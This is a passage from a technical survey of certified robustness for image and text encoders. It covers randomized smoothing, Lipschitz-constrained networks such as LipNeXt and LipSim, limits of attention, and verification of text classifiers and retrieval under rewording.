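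A system that uses the smoothed encoder for every image must instead compare f̂(x) with f̂(x′), and Pautov and colleagues' limit is better for this comparison. In the worked example, f̂(x) has length at least 0.9, because its dot product with the unit vector z is 0.9. Changing the image by 0.25 moves f̂ by at most 0.40, so its direction turns by at most 26.3 degrees and the cosine stays above 0.89. Using Xia and colleagues' theorem for the same comparison requires adding the angles from f̂(x) to z and from z to f̂(x′), and guarantees a cosine of only 0.39.

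Averaging can also give a tighter bound than center smoothing, because the effects of the noise partly cancel. If every noisy embedding were 25.8 degrees from the center (a cosine of 0.9), center smoothing would allow a shift of 51.7 degrees (a cosine of 0.62) even with its theoretical factor of 2. The corresponding cosine for averaging is 0.89. Center smoothing is still more general, since it works for outputs that can't be averaged.

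### Certified cosines for three encoders

Xia and colleagues tested the image encoders CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. They left the encoders' weights unchanged and used 2,500 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, with 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph.

Ordinary encoders perform poorly with this much noise, so Xia and colleagues added two modules. A denoiser with about 10 million parameters cleans each noisy image before it reaches the encoder, and a second small network corrects the embedding. They trained both modules on 5,000 other images from the same 50 classes, mainly to bring the noisy embeddings closer to the clean ones. The theorem still applies with the modules included, provided the corrected embedding has length 1.

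The table shows the average radius within which the cosine is at least 0.5, and the share of photographs with a certified cosine above 0.5 at two lengths. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 throughout.

| Encoder | Average radius, without modules | Average radius, with modules | Certified at 0.25, with modules | Certified at 0.5, with modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 94.3% | 37.2% |
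| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 98.1% | 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 74.0% | 22.0% |

The worked example's values are close to those of a typical photograph in this experiment. A radius of 0.455 corresponds to an average noisy cosine of 0.89. Without the modules, CLIP's radius is 0.101, which corresponds to an average noisy cosine of 0.62.

More noise enlarges the certified radius only if the encoder can tolerate it. The radius is the noise level σ multiplied by a term that shrinks as the noisy embeddings spread out. Doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered CLIP's average radius from 0.118 to 0.101 without the modules, but raised it from 0.267 to 0.455 with them.

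### A radius of 0.5 in pixels

Xia and colleagues don't give the image size or the pixel scale, so to express the radius in terms of pixels, we assume that each image has 150,528 values, like the 224 by 224 colour image in the previous section, on a scale from 0 to 1. Spreading a change of length 0.5, the radius, evenly over these values changes each by 0.5/388 = 0.0013. Image files usually store each value as one of 256 levels, so this is about a third of one level. Raising every value by one level is a change of length 1.52, three times the radius.

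The same radius allows larger changes when they are confined to a small area, such as about 7 levels for every value in a 10 by 10 pixel patch, or half the full range for a single value. The smoothing noise typically changes every value by about half the full range and has a total length of about 194 on the same scale. The method needs this much noise to certify a small change, which is why the denoiser makes so much difference.

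### From a cosine to an answer

A certified cosine of 0.5 guarantees nothing about the photograph in the earlier captions example, which had a critical cosine of 0.998. To certify an answer, Xia and colleagues replace 0.5 with the critical cosine γ:

radius = σ( Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2) )

For the captions example, this is positive only if the average noisy cosine is above 0.998. A radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.5 requires an average of at least 0.9997. With CLIP, only 0.8% of photographs in the ImageNet test had an average above 0.970.

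Xia and colleagues used this formula to certify classes on ImageNet and captions on COCO. The table gives their results for CLIP with both modules and σ = 0.5, together with the certified cosines. The class and caption results also require the answer to be correct.

| Certified property | Length 0 | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine above 0.5 (ImageNet) | – | 94.3% | 37.2% |
| Correct class (ImageNet) | 86.7% | 79.0% | 72.6% |
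| Correct top caption (COCO) | 26.8% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| Correct caption in the top five (COCO) | 37.5% | 4.8% | 4.0% |

For perturbations of length 0.25, more photographs have a certified cosine than a certified class. At 0.5, more have a certified class, so neither certificate can replace the other. On COCO, even the top five captions are hard to certify.

Smoothing also reduces performance on unaltered images. CLIP chose the correct caption for 56.1% of the COCO photographs without smoothing, but the method certified only 26.8% at a length of 0. Less noise reduces this loss. With σ = 0.125, the method certified 51.9% at a length of 0 and 16.8% at 0.25, but none at 0.5. Part of the difficulty may be that Xia and colleagues had trained the modules only on ImageNet photographs.

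Xia and colleagues report a certified ImageNet class for 50.0% of photographs at a perturbation length of 1, but these classes probably don't follow from the certified cosines of CLIP's embedding. With σ = 0.5, the formula can certify a class at that length only if Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) is above 2, however large the margin. Only 9.2% of photographs had a Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) above 1.92, the level needed for a certified cosine above 0.5 at a length of 0.625. At most 9.2% could therefore have a certified class at a length of 1.

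The most likely explanation is that they calculated Ŝ from the output of the trained classification head, which they also scale to length 1. They do describe smoothing the deepest layer for this purpose. If so, the class certificates limit how far the head's output moves, and much of their strength comes from the head's output being less sensitive to noise than the embedding.

Xia and colleagues also smoothed the classifier directly, using the majority vote described at the start of this section. With the same encoder and modules, direct smoothing certified 79.0% of photographs at a length of 0.25, 73.3% at 0.5 and 53.0% at 1, compared with 79.0%, 72.6% and 50.0% for their own method. An engineer who only needs to certify a class therefore gains little from certifying a vector first. But a vector certificate can apply to several tasks, as long as each has a head whose boundaries one can calculate.

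### Sampling error

All these methods estimate an average from random samples, so a certificate should account for the chance that the estimate is too high. The guarantees of Kumar and Goldstein, and of Pautov and colleagues, account for this chance. Xia and colleagues account for it in the majority vote but describe no such correction for Ŝ. Their certified cosines are therefore estimates of what the theorem would guarantee if Ŝ were known exactly, and the comparison with the majority vote slightly favours their method.

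Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on sampling error, can supply the correction. It implies that the average of 10,000 scores between 0 and 1 has at most a 1% chance of being more than 0.015 too high. In the worked example, an estimate of 0.95 then supports only the claim that Ŝ is at least 0.935. The guaranteed cosine at ε = 0.25 falls from 0.75 to 0.69, and the radius for a cosine of 0.5 falls from 0.485 to 0.42. Both would usually fall by less with an inequality that uses the actual spread of the scores.

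The correction matters more when the critical cosine is high. Suppose all 10,000 noisy embeddings of the photograph in the captions example matched the clean one exactly. An engineer could still conclude with 99% confidence only that Ŝ is at least 0.9995. The certified radius for the caption would then be 0.11, and certifying a larger radius would require more samples.

As with random trials, each image's certificate has its own chance of being wrong, but the error comes only from the random samples the engineer draws. If the estimate for an image is sound, the certificate covers every perturbation in the ball, however hard an attacker searches.

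### Smoothing in a running system

The theorem applies to the exact average over all possible noise, but a running system can average only finitely many samples. In their tests of LLaVA, Xia and colleagues averaged eight noisy copies. If the exact average has a length of 0.9, an average of eight typically differs from it by about 0.15, compared with 0.004 for an average of 10,000. A certificate for the running system would have to account for this error.

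They chose eight copies for speed. Only the encoder processes every copy, and the language model runs once on the averaged embedding. The table shows their results for captioning images on one graphics card.

| Noisy copies | Seconds per image | Average cosine under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.562 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.590 |
| 64 | 4.04 | 0.609 |

Using 64 copies instead of 8 takes over four times as long and raises the cosine by only 0.019. If time keeps growing at the same rate, 10,000 copies would take more than nine minutes per image. That could be acceptable for certifying a test set but not for answering a user.

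Smoothing protected LLaVA well against the attacks described earlier, but the theorem doesn't explain why. Changing every colour value of a 224 by 224 image by the 16 levels those attacks allowed gives a perturbation with a total length of about 24, around 50 times the radii in the certification experiment. The theorem gives no guarantee at that distance. Averaging without the added modules provided most of the protection, raising LLaVA's accuracy under the strongest attack from 3.8% to 70.4%. When Xia and colleagues doubled the allowed change to 32 levels, accuracy with smoothing and both modules fell from 87.2% to 35.2%.

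## Can a Lipschitz constant bound how far the output moves?

A Lipschitz constant limits how far a network's output can move under every perturbation of a given length and, unlike randomized smoothing, leaves no chance of sampling error. A function f has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if every pair of inputs satisfies

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖

If a network's Lipschitz constant L is 2, changing an image by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2. Engineers can calculate a valid L from a network's weights, but for most networks that value is far too large to be useful. They get useful certificates mainly by building networks in which L is 1.

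### From a constant to a certified radius

Suppose the output is a vector of class scores with margin M.

1. A perturbation of length ε moves the vector of scores by at most Lε.
2. The nearest tie is M/√2 away from the original scores, as in the earlier example with "cat" and "dog".
3. The decision therefore stays the same as long as Lε is less than M/√2, which means that

ε < M / (L√2)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With a margin of 1.2 and L = 1, it is 1.2/1.414 = 0.85. The factor √2 is the same for every rival class, so the engineer needs to check only the runner-up. Running the network once gives the scores for both the top class and the runner-up.

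A large margin M is little evidence of robustness without a known L, because multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 multiplies both M and L by 10 and leaves the certified radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A classifier with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24.

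### From a constant to a cosine

The same constant also limits how far an embedding can turn. Let r be the length of the original embedding f(x). The perturbed embedding lies in a ball of radius Lε around f(x). If Lε is less than r, the ball doesn't reach the origin, and the largest possible angle θ is between f(x) and a line from the origin that just touches the ball. This line meets the ball's radius at a right angle, which gives a triangle with hypotenuse r and a side of length Lε opposite θ. Therefore

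θ ≤ arcsin( Lε / r )  and  cos θ ≥ √( 1 − (Lε / r)² )

With L = 1, ε = 0.5 and r = 2, the embedding turns by at most 14.5 degrees and the cosine stays above 0.96. If r is 0.6, the limits are 56.4 degrees and 0.55. If r is 0.5 or less, the perturbed embedding could reach the origin, so the bound does not limit its direction.

To certify a decision, the engineer compares this angle with the angle to the nearest boundary. In the captions example, the photograph's embedding could turn by only 3.6 degrees before reaching that boundary. With L = 1 and an embedding of length 1, the photograph's certified radius is the sine of that angle, 0.063.

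The bound is slightly tighter if the encoder scales every embedding to length 1 and L accounts for the scaling. The cosine is then at least 1 − (Lε)²/2, which for Lε = 0.5 is 0.875 instead of 0.866.

### Why multiplying layer constants gives a loose bound

For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) gives the standard rule that the product of the layers' constants is an upper limit on the constant of the whole network.

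If ten layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 3, multiplying the constants gives L = 3¹⁰ = 59,049. With a margin of 1.2, the certified radius is 1.2/(59,049 × 1.414), or about 0.000014. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, changing a single value by one level is a perturbation about 270 times as large as that radius.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a sound upper bound, but it is loose when the direction one layer stretches most is not the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose a ten-layer network's odd-numbered layers multiply the first coordinate by 3 and divide the second by 3, while its even-numbered layers do the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 3, so the product is 59,049. But each pair of layers cancels out, so the network returns its input unchanged and its true constant is 1. With a margin of 1.2, the true constant would certify a radius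 of 0.85.

Calculating the exact constant is NP-hard even for fully connected and convolutional networks, as Kim and colleagues note, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network. Other methods give tighter upper limits than the product but require more computation. A tighter limit can't increase the true distance to the decision boundary, so no sound method could certify more than 0.07 for the ResNet-56 example, where a perturbation of that length removes the margin.

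### CLEVER and the difference between an estimate and a bound

The CLEVER score, proposed by Weng and colleagues in 2018, estimates the constant near one input instead of bounding it. The method samples random points around the input, measures how steeply the output changes at each, and uses extreme value theory to estimate the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. It then uses that estimate to convert the margin into a radius.

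The steepest slope in the sample can't exceed the steepest slope in the neighbourhood, and it is usually smaller. The statistical step is meant to correct for this. If the estimate is still too low, the radius comes out too large, and unsafe perturbations could be declared safe.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample. A staircase function placed in front of a fragile network rounds each input value to one of 255 steps. The slope is then zero except at the jumps, which random samples almost never hit. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant and extremely robust, although it is nearly as fragile as it was without the staircase.

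A staircase function has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. If a network has one input and each ramp takes up a ten-millionth of a step, the ramps have a slope of 10 million, but 1,000 random samples have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing on any of them. Goodfellow also pointed out that computer rounding can produce the same effect by accident, and that CLEVER gives no warning when it happens.

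*On Extensions of CLEVER*, a 2018 reply, argues that these problems are less likely in practice. It says that the method uses the raw class scores, which avoids one common cause of vanishing slopes, and samples widely enough that it is "likely to escape" regions with misleading slopes. The reply accepts that layers with no usable slope need separate treatment. Its argument is a reasonable defence of CLEVER as a way to compare ordinary networks, but it does not provide the guarantee that a certificate requires.

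### Building a network with a constant of 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the product of those constants is also 1, however many layers the network has. A network could easily keep the constant low by shrinking every difference, but that would shrink the margins too. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them.

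Regularization adds a penalty to the training objective. Parseval networks, introduced in 2017, penalise the squared entries of WᵀW − I, which are all zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Training balances this penalty against accuracy, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal. Small deviations compound in a deep network. If each of 32 layers has a constant of 1.05, the product is 4.8, and a certificate that assumed L = 1 could be unsound.

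Parameterization trains unrestricted numbers and uses a fixed formula to turn them into valid weights. For a layer with two coordinates, training could adjust a single number a, which the formula turns into a rotation by the angle a. Every value of a gives an orthogonal matrix, so training can't break the constraint. A simpler formula divides a matrix by its spectral norm, which limits the layer's Lipschitz constant to 1 but may still shrink vectors in other directions. The drawback of parameterization is having to evaluate the formula throughout training.

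Constrained optimization changes the training step instead. An ordinary step would make an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal, so the algorithm removes the part of the step that does this and moves along the set of orthogonal matrices. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduced the compute this takes enough to make it practical for networks with billions of parameters. It uses the first few terms of a series to approximate the calculation that takes the most compute. After each pass through the training data, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

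Image networks usually combine neighbouring pixels with convolutions, which are hard to make orthogonal. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each of four directions and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%.

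The ReLU activation function turns both −1 and −2 into 0, which erases the difference between them. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged, which preserves the length of every activation vector.

### Training for large margins

A network with L = 1 can still have margins too small for useful certificates, so training has to enlarge them. A common method is to penalise each image by the amount its margin falls short of the required margin, which is √2ε for L = 1 and a target radius of ε. For a target radius of 0.5, the required margin is 0.71, so an image with a margin of 0.30 adds 0.41 to the penalty.

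Because the Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly the scores can change, increasing the margin for one image can reduce it for another. BRONet, a convolutional network from 2025, uses a training objective that gives less weight to images whose margins are already well above the target. Brau and colleagues describe this as moving the network's limited capacity to images whose margins are still too small.

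Hu and colleagues report the following results for CIFAR-10 at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The largest radius is about the same as changing every colour value in the image by two levels out of 255. Some networks were also trained on extra images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
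|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

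Among the networks trained without generated images, AOL, an older design, has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.42 but the lowest ordinary accuracy. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt improved its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 0.42 by 12 points. The largest LipNeXt, trained with the same kind of data, has more than seven times as many parameters as BRONet, but its certified accuracy at that radius is only 1.3 points higher.

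ImageNet is harder because it has 1,000 classes. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy, trained for 0.14 | Certified at 0.14 | Accuracy, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

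LipNeXt's advantage is clearest at a radius of 1, where its certified accuracy is 8 points higher than LiResNet's. At 0.14, Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3 points over earlier work, but the lead over BRONet with generated images is only 0.5 points. In tests on 400 of the classes, LipNeXt's certified accuracy at a radius of 1 kept rising with width, from 22.9% to 30.0% as the width quadrupled. Making the network deeper than 32 layers helped much less.

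These certificates hold with certainty and need only one run of the network, while smoothing needs thousands, but they come with lower accuracy on unaltered images. LipNeXt's accuracy is 57.0%, below the 86.6% that Liu and colleagues measured for a DINO v2 encoder with a linear probe, though DINO v2 had far more training data. Xia and colleagues' smoothing results aren't comparable with LipNeXt's, because their ImageNet test had only 50 classes and used CLIP's pretrained encoder.

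### A perceptual distance with a proved bound

A Lipschitz constant can also certify a distance that people use directly. DreamSim measures how similar two images look by the cosine distance between their embeddings from several encoders, including CLIP and DINO. Its developers adjusted it to match human judgements in the NIGHT dataset, where people chose which of two variations was closer to a reference image.

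*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamSim matched human judgements 96.2% of the time on unaltered images. When an attack changed the reference image by a Euclidean distance of 0.5, agreement fell to 46.3%, and at a distance of 2 it fell to 0.9%. In a separate attack on 500 ImageNet images, changes of Euclidean distance 1 raised the average DreamSim distance between an image and its altered copy from 0 to about 0.6, even though the two looked the same to a person.

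LipSim replaces DreamSim's encoders with a single network with L = 1, trained to imitate their embeddings. The last step scales each embedding to length 1. Scaling can magnify differences between short vectors, since a vector of length 0.1 grows tenfold, so the guarantee requires every embedding to have a length of at least 1 before scaling. Ghazanfari and colleagues add a constant vector to make this more likely. If an embedding is still too short, the system gives no answer, though this never happened on NIGHT.

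For embeddings of length 1, the distance between images x and u is 1 − f(x) · f(u). If x changes by δ, the distance changes by (f(x + δ) − f(x)) · f(u), ignoring the sign. Since f(x + δ) − f(x) has length at most ‖δ‖ and f(u) has length 1, the distance changes by at most ‖δ‖. For an image and its altered copy, the relation between cosine and Euclidean distance gives a tighter limit of ‖δ‖²/2. A change of length 0.5 can therefore produce a LipSim distance of at most 0.125 between them.

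Ghazanfari and colleagues certify which variation is closer by dividing the difference between the two distances by the Euclidean distance between the variations' embeddings. The engineer did the same calculation for the captions, dividing the margin by ‖t_y − t_k‖. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.42 and the embeddings are 0.4 apart, the certified radius is 0.12/0.4 = 0.30. The general formula, margin/(L√2), would give only 0.06, because L is √2 for the pair of distances and the formula doesn't account for how similar the variations are.

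LipSim agreed with people on 85.6% of unaltered examples, about 11 points less than DreamSim, and on 82.9% under an attack of length 0.5. For the version that scored 85.6%, Ghazanfari and colleagues could certify only 62.9% agreement at a radius of 0.14 and 11.2% at 0.42. Training for larger margins raised certified agreement at 0.42 to 23.5% but lowered agreement on unaltered images to 82.9%. The attack result is probably a better estimate of LipSim's typical robustness, but only the certified figures are guaranteed.

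### Why standard attention has no finite constant

CLIP's image encoder and most language models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different tokens or image patches. For each token, attention computes scores by taking the dot product of that token's query vector with every token's key vector. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. Queries, keys and values all depend on the input, so the input affects both the weights and the vectors being averaged.

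Kim and colleagues prove that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, R and −R, and each token's query, key and value equal the token itself. The first token's scores are all 0, so its output is the plain average, 0. If the first token changes slightly, the weights shift towards R or −R. The output's rate of change at this point is the variance of the tokens plus 1/3, or (2R² + 1)/3. This is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, and it grows without limit as R increases. With R = 100, changing the first token from 0 to 0.03 moves its output from 0 to about 95.

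Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded. Pixel values are bounded, and many transformers rescale tokens before attention, which bounds them too. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) suggests using the size of the allowed input region to control how sensitive attention can be. But *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, explains that the known bounds on the constant grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. Rescaling can also greatly magnify small changes when a token's coordinates are nearly equal.

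Some designers change or remove attention. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance and used the same weights for queries and keys. This gives a finite Lipschitz constant for all inputs, but their Euclidean bound still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. *LipShiFT* (2025) replaces attention in an image transformer with a shift whose constant is 1, much as LipNeXt does. These networks can have useful certificates, but the certificates don't apply to existing models such as CLIP.

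Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept a modified form of attention and limited the weights throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter language model, with a Lipschitz constant L below 10, predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to loosen the limits until the bound on L reached 10²⁶⁴. A margin of 1.2 would then give a radius below 10⁻²⁶⁴.

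The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is probably extremely loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with that bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case, but measurements on one batch can't replace the bound in a certificate. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

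A certificate for one perturbation set can be much tighter than a constant that has to hold for every input. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, bounds the output of a single attention head, one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. The main difficulty is the product of query and key, rather than the softmax. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens if the query can vary along with the keys, but it can be done efficiently if the query is fixed or the allowed changes are a list of token substitutions.

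For harder cases, Ataei gives an upper limit whose error shrinks with the square of the perturbation size. In tests on every head of GPT-2 small, this limit was typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from linear bound propagation, a standard technique that bounds one operation at a time. The limit applies to changes in the vectors that one head reads, so certifying the model's answer would also require bounds for the layers before and after that head.

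## Can embedding distance certify behaviour under changes of wording or meaning?

Embedding distance can certify behaviour under changes of wording, but the certificate covers only rewordings that an engineer lists in advance or a region of embedding space whose sentences nobody can list. A certificate about changes of meaning also requires sentences with nearby embeddings to have similar meanings, which is often not the case when an edit adds "not" or changes a date.

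### Why a ball around a sentence proves little

Every pixel value in a photograph can change slightly and the result is still a picture, but the smallest possible edit to text replaces, adds or removes a whole character. There is no intermediate step between "now" and "not", for example. Methods that need a continuous set of inputs therefore vary the sentence's embedding instead.

A ball around an embedding is a poor substitute for a set of sentences. Most vectors in it are not the embedding of any sentence, and nobody can invert the encoder to find the ones that are. Sentences whose embeddings do fall in the ball may also differ in meaning. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap and measure how it affects text classifiers.

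The experiments use two datasets containing questions that a chatbot may have to recognise for legal or safety reasons. In the first, half of the 6,800 questions ask, in some form, whether the user is talking to a machine. In the second, about half of the 2,917 questions are medical. An existing encoder, Sentence-BERT, embeds each question, and a small two-layer network with 30 inputs decides whether it is one the chatbot should recognise. The proofs cover only this small network and assume nothing about how the encoder produced the embedding.

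Casadio and colleagues first drew a cube around the embedding of each critical question, allowing every coordinate to change by up to ε. With ε = 0.005, the verifier ERAN proved that the network classifies every point correctly in 97.9% of the medical cubes. But when they generated 11,209 rewordings of the medical questions, only 10 had embeddings inside any of the cubes. Raising ε to 0.05 multiplies each cube's volume by 10³⁰, because the embeddings have 30 coordinates. The larger cubes contained 28.5% of the rewordings, but ERAN could verify only 5.0% of these cubes. An engineer who looked only at the share of cubes verified would choose the smaller ones, even though they contain almost none of the rewordings.

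### Boxes around rewordings

Casadio and colleagues got better results by building each region from sentences.

1. Take a question, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", and generate rewordings. Simple rules add typing errors, delete or repeat words, or change the word order, and a language model can rewrite the whole sentence.
2. Embed the question and all its rewordings.
3. Rotate the coordinates so that the axes follow the directions in which the embeddings vary most.
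4. Find the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These limits define a box that contains all the embeddings.
5. Use a verifier to try to prove that the network puts every point in the box in the critical class.

With two coordinates, for example, the embeddings (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.7) give a box from 0.2 to 0.3 in the first coordinate and from 0.4 to 0.7 in the second. The box includes the corner (0.3, 0.7), although no rewording has that embedding. A tighter shape would exclude the corner, but calculating one takes far too long in many dimensions.

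The boxes for the robot questions had about the same average volume as the larger cubes but contained 47.7% of the generated rewordings, compared with 38.5% for the cubes. Together, the boxes fill about 6 parts in 10²³ of the space that encloses all the training questions. They were also easier to verify than the cubes, especially after Casadio and colleagues switched to Marabou, a complete verifier, and trained the network on the worst points they could find in each box. Even then, more than half of the proofs for the robot questions failed. The table shows the share of boxes verified.

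| Questions and rewordings | Ordinary network, ERAN | Ordinary network, Marabou | Network trained on the boxes, Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, word-level edits | 1.8% | 11.7% | 45.1% |
| Medical questions, rewritten sentences | 50.1% | 61.6% | 82.2% |

A third verifier, αβ-CROWN, proved that 88.4% of the medical boxes were safe for the trained network, so at least some of the boxes that Marabou did not prove were safe.

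The 47.7% figure includes rewordings in every box, even those no verifier could prove. In a second set of experiments, with rewordings by the chatbot Vicuna, Casadio and colleagues appear to count only verified boxes. The best networks' verified boxes contained 21.7% of the rewordings of robot questions and 70.6% of the medical ones. But the total numbers of rewordings match the numbers generated to build the boxes. If these were the same sentences, the percentages mostly repeat the verification rate and are weak evidence about other wordings.

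### Wrong meanings inside a verified region

A proof that the network treats a whole box as one class is harmful if the box contains a sentence from another class. To measure this, Casadio and colleagues reworded the questions outside the critical class and checked whether any of their embeddings fell in a verified box. Their embedding error is the share of boxes that contain at least one such sentence.

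The error was zero for the medical questions and at most 0.09%, or 3 boxes out of 3,400, for the robot questions. The 3,400 seems to include boxes that the verifier could not prove, but the 3 must count only verified boxes, because the same boxes gave different error counts with different networks. The network with 3 faulty boxes had about 744 verified ones, so the error among verified boxes was about 0.4%. One of the misplaced sentences was "You a chump", a rewording of "Are you a chump?". Such an error would make the chatbot announce that it is a machine when nobody had asked, which Casadio and colleagues consider tolerable, but it would matter more if the verified class were "safe to answer".

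The embedding error is also a test result, based on about 40,000 sentences, so other sentences with the wrong meaning may fall in the boxes. It also misses rewordings that are no longer robot questions, because it counts every rewording of a robot question as one. Two people checked a sample of these rewordings. Of those written by Vicuna, one person judged that 20% no longer belonged to the original class, and the other judged that 24% didn't. They often disagreed about which ones, partly because it isn't always clear whether a question calls for disclosure. If they are even roughly right, many boxes include sentences that should get a different answer, and verifying those boxes proves that these sentences get the wrong answer.

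Casadio and colleagues tried to remove bad rewordings by dropping any whose embedding had a cosine of 0.6 or less with the original. This removed 33% of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions with Sentence-BERT, but only 18% with a larger GPT-based encoder. After they filtered the rewordings and retrained the network, the share of verified boxes rose from 15.9% to 21.9%, but the number of boxes containing a sentence from the wrong class rose from 1 to 3. Those counts are too small to show that the filter caused harm, but they don't suggest that it helped. The filter also relies on the encoder to judge whether meaning is preserved, and whether it can do so is the question here.

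### A certificate for search results

Search systems often embed a query and return the documents whose embeddings are similar enough to it. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, certifies that a document stays above the similarity threshold when the user words the query differently. Let q be the embedding of the query, q′ the embedding of a rewording and d the embedding of a document, all of length 1. Then

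|q · d − q′ · d| = |(q − q′) · d| ≤ ‖q − q′‖ ‖d‖ = ‖q − q′‖

If no rewording moves the query's embedding by more than r, the similarity to any document therefore changes by at most r.

Suppose a document has a similarity of 0.82 to the query and the threshold is 0.75. If r is 0.05, the similarity stays at or above 0.77, so the system still returns the document. If all we know is that the cosine between the query and each rewording is at least 0.99, r could be as large as 0.14. The similarity could then fall to 0.68, which is below the threshold, so the bound can't certify that the system will return the document. Certifying this document requires a cosine above 0.9975. Schubert's angle bound is tighter but still requires 0.9936.

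The proof covers only the rewordings that the engineer lists in advance. Finding r means embedding every rewording on the list and taking the largest distance, so none goes untested. Adding rewordings makes the guarantee more useful but can weaken the bound, because r can only grow or stay the same.

The engineer already has to embed every rewording, so they could also compare each one with the document directly and get an exact answer. But the bound holds for every document embedding of length 1, including those of documents added to the collection later.

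Koomullil checks the argument with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The Lean proof takes the inequality in the middle of the formula as an axiom, which is safe because the inequality is a standard theorem. The proof also assumes that every rewording on the list keeps the meaning of the query, which Lean cannot check.

### Edits that change a key attribute

A useful encoder should move an embedding further when an edit changes the meaning than when it changes only the wording. Koomullil tested this on 209 short questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. GPT-5 wrote 25 rewordings and 15 meaning-changing edits of each question, and three other language models checked them. A question passed if every meaning-changing edit moved the embedding further than every rewording did.

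Only 29.7% of the questions passed with an OpenAI encoder, and 19.6% with an open one. For any question that fails, no distance threshold can accept all the rewordings and reject all the changes of meaning. The table shows how the OpenAI encoder's result depends on the kinds of edit.

| Rewordings | Changes of meaning | Questions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing, capitals and punctuation | Different person, place or thing | 96.7% |
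| Spacing, capitals and punctuation | Negation | 86.5% |
| Heavy paraphrase | Different person, place or thing | 84.7% |
| Heavy paraphrase | One attribute, such as a date | 45.0% |

A heavy paraphrase can replace most of the words in a short question, while changing a date replaces only one or two. For more than half of the questions, at least one edit that changed an attribute moved the embedding no further than at least one paraphrase did. Koomullil did this breakdown after seeing the overall result and calls it exploratory.

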